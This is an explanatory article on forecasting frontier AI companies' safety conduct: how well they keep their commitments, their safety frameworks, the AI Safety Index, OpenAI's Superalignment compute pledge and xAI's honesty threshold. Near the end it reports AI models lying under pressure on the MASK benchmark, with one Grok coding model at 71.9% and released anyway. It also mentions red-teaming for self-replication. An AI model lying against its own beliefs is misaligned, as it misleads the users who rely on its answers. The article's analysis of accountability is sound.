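# Predicting what frontier AI developers will do: employee disclosures, incentives and public commitments

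## What is being predicted, and what makes evidence useful

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. All five companies make their most important decisions in private, and legislators, investors, journalists and safety researchers often have to plan before they learn the outcome. They therefore base their forecasts on promises, leaks, company filings and the known incentives of the people in charge.

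Most of what they try to foresee is one of these:

- Whether a company will release a model, delay it or hold it back. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave the model only to selected technology partners, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, because it judged the model's cybersecurity capabilities too advanced for broad release.
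- Whether it will keep, tighten or loosen its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy often contains if-then commitments: if a model reaches a named capability, the company takes a named step, such as a safeguard or a pause.
- How many people and how much computing power it will give to safety work.
- Whether it will let outsiders in, and how far. An embedded evaluator, for instance, is an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.
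- How it will treat employees who object, in private or in public.
- Which rules it will support or oppose when governments propose them, both in its own statements and through its lobbyists.

A forecast also needs a question with a date and an agreed test, so that people can check the forecast against what happens. For example, a forecaster could ask whether Anthropic will publish a system card on the day it next releases a flagship model, rather than whether Anthropic will act responsibly.

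### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A forecast usually starts with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. The companies' record on earlier promises provides some real base rates, but the numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose developers have announced a release date for a major model 100 times and missed it by more than a month 20 times. The base rate of a long delay is then 20%, which as odds is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

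Then a newspaper reports that a company's safety team has asked for more time. What matters is how much more often such leaks come before delays than before punctual releases. This is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a leak of this sort precedes 60% of delays and 15% of punctual releases, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds:

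posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and counting the cases gives the same result. Leaks preceded 12 of the 20 delays and 12 of the 80 punctual releases, so half of the 24 releases with leaks were delayed. A leak is strong evidence of a delay, but it raises the probability only to 50% because just 20% of all releases were delayed.

The company might instead publish a blog post saying that it takes safety seriously. If companies publish such posts before 95% of delays and 95% of punctual releases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 20%.

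Two problems with this arithmetic come up often with AI companies. First, the forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable, and a narrower class, such as models with dangerous cyber capabilities, contains fewer cases. Second, the forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If three newspapers quote the same engineer, that is one leak, and counting it three times gives odds of 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 94%, from one person's account.

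### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it, sincerely or not, has no direct downside for the speaker. Such statements can still be informative, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much. In the model, a sender sends a message about a value that only the sender knows, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. Under the paper's further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

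Suppose a new model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the value. A regulator wants to set restrictions equal to the danger, while the company wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual restrictions and the level it wants. In the most informative reporting scheme that the company has no incentive to break, it reports "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds with restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants restrictions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching reports. A scheme with more than two reports would fail because the company would understate the danger. Once the gap in preferences reaches 0.25, the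 cut-off reaches 1, so the company reports "low" no matter what it knows and the regulator learns nothing.

"Low" covers seven tenths of the possibilities and "high" covers three tenths, so an admission of danger is more informative than an assurance of safety. The reverse is true if a company gains from looking powerful. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. Full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, and messages convey no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

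In June 2026, for example, Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in frontier development across countries, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to slow it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* compared these statements with what the companies did in the same weeks. Anthropic released its most capable public model so far, and both companies filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. The article pointed out that a company gives up nothing by calling for coordination. Neither company answered the publication's questions. The criticism is partly fair, but both proposals were about slowing everyone together, so a launch does not contradict them. The proposals did, however, give outsiders almost no information about the next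 launch.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A test result in a system card is closer to verifiable disclosure when outsiders can rerun the test on the released model. If outsiders know that a company ran such a test but the card omits the result, they have reason to suspect that the result was bad.

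### Costly signals

If talk is this limited, an outsider does better to look for a costly signal, an act or statement that would leave someone who did not mean it worse off. The idea goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot see how productive applicants are. Less productive workers produce 1 unit and more productive workers produce 2. Education adds nothing to output in the example, but a level y of it costs the less productive y and the more productive only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive will not get that education if 1 > 2 − y*, so if y* is above 1. The more productive will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive get the education, so the employer can infer productivity from it.

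A signal separates the better type from the worse only if it is easier for the better type to send. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone makes the same choice. A safety team of 200 is expensive, but if a careless company would also pay for one, for recruitment or to please customers, its existence has a likelihood ratio near 1. People who write about AI companies often miss this and treat any large expense as proof of good intent. Spence also limited his model to signalers who are numerous and seldom appear in the market, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signaling. Frontier developers are few and make promises year after year, so breaking a promise might itself harm them.

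*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) examines that possibility for heads of state. A leader can sink costs by paying up front, as when mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, despite a greater risk of war. Fearon concedes that real leaders do not always follow the model's logic against bluffing.

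In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the signaler bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on later conduct. Varying these separately gives four kinds. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adopts all four and looks for examples in AI.

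| Kind of signal | When the signaler pays | Example in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only on backing out | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever follows | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever follows | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once, though later conduct can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

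The first row is troublesome because a company can easily post a pledge on its blog, but the pledge binds the company only if customers, staff, investors or regulators will penalize it for breaking the pledge. The pledges of September 2026 to admit outside evaluators raise the question of whether anyone will impose such a penalty.

Quek also ran experiments on the four kinds of cost. A low cost made a signal more credible than a free one only if the cost was reducible. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The experiments tested a theory about states, and they measured what persuades an audience rather than what predicts the signaler's conduct.

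### Two signals from AI companies

The CSET report's company cases are OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Anthropic at first decided not to release Claude and did so only after ChatGPT came out. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as showing that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush that would cut corners, and they classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

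OpenAI also waited to release GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out the following March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the safety work done before the release. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card did well among researchers but poorly as a general signal of commitment to safety, because rivals were already hurrying in response to ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. They concluded that not all signals are intentional.

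Altman objected to the report, which Toner co-wrote while she sat on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, citing The New York Times, he met with her to discuss it and wrote in an email that it had put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Her board seat gave her unusual knowledge of one of the two companies and also a stake in the comparison.

The Claude case is weaker evidence than the report suggests. Outsiders can't distinguish a delay for safety from a delay because the product isn't ready, so a forecaster would need to know how often safety-minded companies delay releases and how often other companies do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the general problem as fakeability, or how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. It adds that a signal's meaning can shift over time under bad incentives. System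 cards can have both problems. The existence of a card is informative if only careful developers publish them, but once buyers and legislators expect one from every developer, careless developers publish them too, and the forecaster has to examine the card's contents.

### Selection effects

Evidence from employees is also subject to a selection effect, meaning that outsiders are more likely to hear from some employees than from others. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI toward systems that people may be unable to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his exit and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade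 above 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. A count of alarmed resignations would include Coxon but miss Hubinger and any colleagues who are not worried and never post.

One public resignation can be very weak evidence that a large company is careless. In a company of 2,000 people (the numbers are again invented), each employee might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting in public alarm in a given year if the company is careful, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is careless. The probability of at least one such resignation is then about 86% at the careful company and above 99% at the careless one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. The number of resignations is more informative, since the expected number is two a year at the careful company and six at the careless one.

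### Sincerity and conduct

Arguments about AI companies tend to run together two questions: whether a leader means what he or she says, and whether the company will do the thing. The first bears on the second only through this sum:

P(company acts) = P(sincere) × P(acts, if sincere) + P(insincere) × P(acts, if insincere)

Suppose a company with a sincere leader would keep a given promise 50% of the time, and one with an insincere leader would keep it 30% of the time, because law or embarrassment sometimes compels even insincere leaders. An observer who thinks the leader is 50% likely to be sincere should forecast a 40% chance that the company keeps the promise. If the observer becomes 90% sure that the leader is sincere, the forecast should rise only to 48%. Sincerity matters more when the leader is freer to choose, because the gap between the two companies' chances of keeping the promise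 is then wider.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to destroy its rivals, describes two reasons a sincere promise might be broken. A "type shift" is a change in intentions, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. A "power shift" is a change in stakes, in which the gain from breaking a promise outgrows the penalty that seemed sufficient when the promise was made. Both carry over to companies, although companies also answer to courts and regulators, which states mostly do not. The second looks especially relevant to a business like Anthropic, which investors reportedly valued at $965 billion in its last funding round before it filed for a public listing. A reputational penalty that would have deterred a small laboratory may not deter a company of that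 size.

One person's views also may not predict what a company does. In the same week as Coxon's exit, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, replied to such warnings in general that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Pachocki can be sincere even if Bores is right about the lobbying. But OpenAI's conduct on the last few audit bills is a better basis than Pachocki's warning for forecasting how it will treat the next one.

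## How often commitments have been kept

The eight voluntary commitments on AI that companies made to the White House in 2023 provide a larger sample than a few audit bills. Seven companies signed in July of that year (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen. The White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did next. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check and scored all sixteen companies.

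### Turning promises into points

The White House text doesn't define what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from it word for word, called them indicators, and wrote a test for each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents were enough to pass the test, and 0 otherwise. News reports, leaks, outside analyses and anything published after December 31, 2024 did not count. The researchers read each company's model reports, blog posts and policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for documents they had missed. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion.

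Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 points). The table shows the scores by commitment for the four frontier developers that signed.

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
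| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
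| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting them. The average score was 17%, but it rises to 23% if Palantir gets all three points by default, as it does in the researchers' detailed score sheet. Palantir sells software to governments and, as far as the researchers knew, doesn't develop frontier models. Meta's zero is debatable because the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and the study scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta publishes.

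The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra two months explained the gap, because both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspected that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business. Inflection supports this explanation, since it signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. The July text defined its scope by naming models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. So being one of the companies the White House had in mind seems to matter more than signing early.

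OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together earned 92 of a possible 120 points, or 77%. For a forecast about a frontier developer, that is a better baseline than the average of all sixteen companies.

### One indicator, step by step

The seventh commitment includes the phrase "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Trust and safety teams deal with abuse of a company's products. To make the phrase testable, Wang and colleagues required a company's documents to mention such a team explicitly and to show that it had enough resources and authority to monitor risks and act on them.

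Two of the sixteen companies (12.5%) passed, Google and Inflection. Google's documents describe ethics reviews and impact assessments that its Trust and Safety team carries out before a launch. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but it scored 0 because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic also scored 0, because naming faster safety work as a company goal doesn't show that a particular team has any power. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and Apple had a Responsible AI team, but neither got the point. The researchers found nothing relevant for Nvidia.

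A company with a powerful team that it never describes in public gets the same zero as a company that has abolished its team, so a reader who sees only the total can't distinguish the two.

### Why 52% is not the chance that a company keeps its word

Suppose a company keeps 80% of its promises but publishes proof for only 65% of the ones it keeps. Under this rubric it would score 52% (0.80 × 0.65), the same as a company that keeps 52% of its promises and documents all of them.

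Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish evidence. They still think it fair to score companies on disclosure, because the promises were public and high-profile and the companies claim to favor transparency. That is a reasonable way to press for more disclosure, but a forecaster who counts every zero as a breach will underestimate how often companies keep their commitments. The problem is worst for weight security, since companies have good reason not to reveal their defenses to thieves. Silence is still some evidence that a company hasn't acted, because companies usually want credit for what they do well.

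Other features of the rubric raise scores. Eight of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, yet each received all four points for marking such content. Excluding those 32 automatic points, the companies together scored 224 out of 448, or half. All sixteen got a point for describing what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. Companies also lost no points for contradictory conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

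The average also depends on how the White House worded the commitments, because a commitment that yields seven indicators counts more than three times as much as one that yields two. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49%. The scores don't measure whether a company did anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report some months after signing, partly to clarify what they changed.

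### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the results. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases, because IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had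 published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. About ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had therefore published a full framework.

Some of the twelve were late. An earlier version of METR's list showed Nvidia with no framework and xAI with only a draft. xAI's final framework is dated August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

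All five frontier developers eventually published safety policies, but the Seoul promise doesn't explain all five. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by August 2024. The promise more plausibly prompted the companies that had no policy beforehand, some of which published in the week of the deadline.

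A published framework can contain very little, so METR also checked each one for nine elements. These elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, a testing schedule, and conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

| Frontier developer | Elements present, of nine | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research |
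| OpenAI | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | 9 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | 6 | Malicious use, including cyber and mass-casualty weapons; loss of control |

xAI's framework lacked conditions for halting development, a testing schedule, and a commitment to testing methods that bring out a model's full abilities. Among all twelve companies, Cohere's had the fewest elements, with four.

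METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strict it was. All twelve frameworks also had provisions for changing them later. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. A company can comply with its current policy and still drop a promise that outsiders were relying on, so anyone counting kept promises must first decide how to count rewritten ones.

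### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, asks a panel of experts to judge the companies' overall safety practices. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not answer.

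Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0. The table below compares the results with those of a year earlier, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with the White House scores.

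| Company | White House score | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

OpenAI's grade is listed as C in the institute's 2026 scorecard but as C+ in its written results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

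The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided an earlier pledge to pause unilaterally if its models approached a danger line. Some of the companies had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet all four companies have a higher overall score than in July 2025. Small changes in the score mean little, since the institute has added indicators and a reviewer since last year. The overall score is also a poor measure of whether a company keeps its word, because pause pledges are one part of one area out of six, and a company can give up its most demanding promise and still see its average rise.

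The panel's judgments are open to question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. These doubts apply much more to the grades than to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

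In the evidence here, frontier developers' records differ by the kind of promise. All five developers published a framework, which requires little sacrifice and nobody else's cooperation. But the pledge that could have made them lose a lead over their rivals was weakened in four cases out of four. These samples are tiny, and a weakened pledge isn't necessarily a broken one. Still, a forecaster who used a single rate for both kinds of promise would get both wrong.

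### Promises in other fields

Researchers in other fields have counted kept promises for longer, often with better data on outcomes. The closest parallel may be corporate climate targets, which companies also set themselves and announce publicly. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets expired in 2020. They found that 633 companies (61%) had met their target, 88 (8%) had missed it, and the target had disappeared from the reporting of the other 320 (31%).

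The silent companies make a large difference to the base rate:

- If every silent company failed, 61% of the companies kept their promise.
- If the count leaves the silent companies out, 88% did (633 of 721).
- If every silent company succeeded, 92% did.

The White House rubric corresponds to the first of these methods. Its total doesn't separate silence from evidence of failure, so nobody can work out the other two figures for AI companies from the total alone. Jiang and colleagues also looked for consequences of the 88 failures. They found that only three attracted media coverage and that there was no significant reaction in the companies' share prices. Missing a target therefore seems to have done these companies very little harm.

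A less encouraging example is Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that the American chemical industry's trade association started in the years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with nonmembers, using the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report. Members improved more slowly. King and Lenox took this as a sign of how hard self-regulation is without explicit penalties.

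King and Lenox's result is a reason for caution about the 74% average of the Frontier Model Forum's members. Wang and colleagues measured what companies say about themselves, and chemical companies in Responsible Care might also have done well on a count of published environmental policies. King and Lenox could compare emissions instead, because the law required members and nonmembers to report the same ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies' safety practices, or a group of similar companies that never signed to compare them with.

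Political parties keep more of their pledges than their reputation suggests, at least when they have the power to act. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone were the most likely to fulfill their pledges. Parties in coalitions did better if they held the government's chief executive post or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. An AI company deciding whether to publish a document resembles a party governing alone. A promise to slow down is closer to a coalition pledge, because how much a company loses by keeping it depends on what the other companies do. The comparison is limited, because the public can't vote a company out for breaking its promises, as it can a governing party.

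### Does scoring compliance reward vagueness?

Some people who track AI companies' promises object to scoring compliance at all. A list of broken promises can only include companies that promised something definite enough to break. A company that makes several real commitments and breaks one may well be safer than one that makes none, but it looks worse on the list, so companies that care about the list will promise less.

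A year after the White House pledges, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI safety tracking site AI Lab Watch, described the related problem of vague wording. He told the news site Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, companies had promised to reward people who report flaws, but in language so loose that a program excluding many flaws in the models arguably complied. Transformer reported that OpenAI's program excluded issues with its models. But Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment, citing a 2023 OpenAI document.

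The White House scores allow a partial test of whether companies do better on vague promises. Twelve companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research" and 11 for "protecting children", both vague phrases. But only two got it for empowering trust and safety teams and none for helping citizens understand AI, which are just as vague. How strict the scorer's test was seems to have mattered more than how the promise was worded.

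Specific wording did lower companies' scores in one case. The White House text lists the risks that red-teaming should cover, including whether a model can copy itself and what it can do with tools. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered the whole list. Google tested for a broad range of risks but scored 0 because its tests left out the effects of tool use. Microsoft scored 0 because it didn't cover self-replication. Meta also scored 0. It had told Transformer that it didn't test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. A looser promise to "test for serious risks" would probably have earned all three companies the point.

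In the White House study, though, every signatory agreed to the same text, so no company could gain on another signatory by promising less. A company could avoid the commitments only by not signing, and xAI did not sign. The objection applies much more strongly to comparisons of safety frameworks, because each company writes its own. If one company makes ten definite promises and keeps seven, while another makes two easy ones and keeps both, their compliance rates are 70% and 100%, although the first company has done more. Something similar has already happened with pause pledges. The reviewers named four companies that weakened theirs. xAI was not among them, but in December 2025 its framework had no condition for halting development to weaken.

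Grading against a fixed standard avoids this problem. The same reviewers gave xAI's framework a D and Anthropic's a B−, even though they criticized Anthropic most sharply for retreating. The drawback is that the grades depend on what the reviewers think a good framework contains, and they no longer measure whether companies keep their promises. A table with separate entries for "never promised", "promised but not done" and "done" would preserve both kinds of information, and a company would look better for promising something than for promising nothing. Research on election pledges counts only statements specific enough for a reader to check whether the party fulfilled them. Under that rule, "protecting children" would not count, so companies would get neither credit nor blame for it.

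If-then commitments also need to be counted separately. AI Lab Watch encourages companies to make their promises depend on warning signs. For expensive measures that work only if everyone adopts them, the site recommends promising to adopt them once all the other frontier developers give assurances that they will too. Such promises are definite and often sensible, but usually the condition hasn't been met, and counting them as kept in the meantime would inflate a company's record. A developer whose models have never reached a pause threshold hasn't yet had to choose between its pledge and its next release, so the fact that it hasn't broken the pledge should barely change a forecast of what it would choose.

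## How commitments are honoured, reinterpreted or withdrawn

Classifying promises only as kept or broken leaves out much of what happens to them. A company may keep a promise late, interpret it narrowly, devote too few resources to it, or delete it before it comes due. Frontier developers did all of these between 2023 and 2026, and in two cases a company kept a promise that was to its disadvantage.

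### A fifth of the computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contained two versions of the same promise. In the opening lines, OpenAI said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" is computing power, mostly access to specialized chips.) Further down, OpenAI promised that share "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would reasonably have thought the compute was for the new team.

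Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said it never got close to the promised 20%. The team received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

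The six sources were describing one small team, so their accounts aren't six independent pieces of evidence. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources also disagreed about the timing, which makes it less likely that they were all repeating one story. Most thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned, while one thought it had existed from the start.

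In the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, lawmakers asked what the company was doing to provide the 20% or, failing that, what percentage safety research actually received. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that summer that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. The line about "many teams" partly supports this. But in its 2023 post, OpenAI promised the chips specifically to superintelligence alignment and described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate. If OpenAI counts that work toward the 20%, it is reading the promise more loosely than either version allows.

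Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, either. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or almost nothing until the last. The difference is large because the promise covered only the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, for example, 20% of the original capacity would be 2.5% of the total by the fourth year, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

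The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil the literal promise by doing most of the work in the final year. To check whether it had, an outsider would need to know OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 and how much of it has since gone to alignment. A forecaster who asked in 2023 whether the Superalignment team would get a fifth of that capacity can be fairly confident that the answer was no. The public may never learn whether OpenAI keeps the promise as it now describes it.

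### Deciding what a rule covers

xAI's promise about honesty was much easier to check. In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) set a condition for deploying its systems: a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six months earlier, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) had still contained placeholders such as "X%" where limits were supposed to go.

MASK is a set of questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as playing a spokesman for a company that wants to deny a product fault. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

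Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It said the result posed no serious concerns for now because the model was for coding and was not expected to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the rate, because it taught the model to answer every query that did not show a clear intent to do prohibited things.

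xAI argued that the score was harmless and never mentioned the 50% limit. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, summarized this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, which goes slightly further than xAI did. xAI's argument is also weak on its own terms, because xAI acknowledged in the same document that people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher added that losing control is arguably a greater risk with a model that carries out tasks by itself. An AI Lab Watch post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that the limit had no exception for particular uses.

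xAI did have a clause that it could have cited. At the end of the framework it allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous cyber abilities that it might release to trusted defenders. A limit with this exception is more like a default, and a forecaster who read only the sentence about MASK would have been too confident.

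The other results for Grok models are either closer to the limit than the coding model's result or well below the limit. They come from xAI's documents except where noted.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast (Microsoft's figures) | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 (figures from The Decoder) | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |
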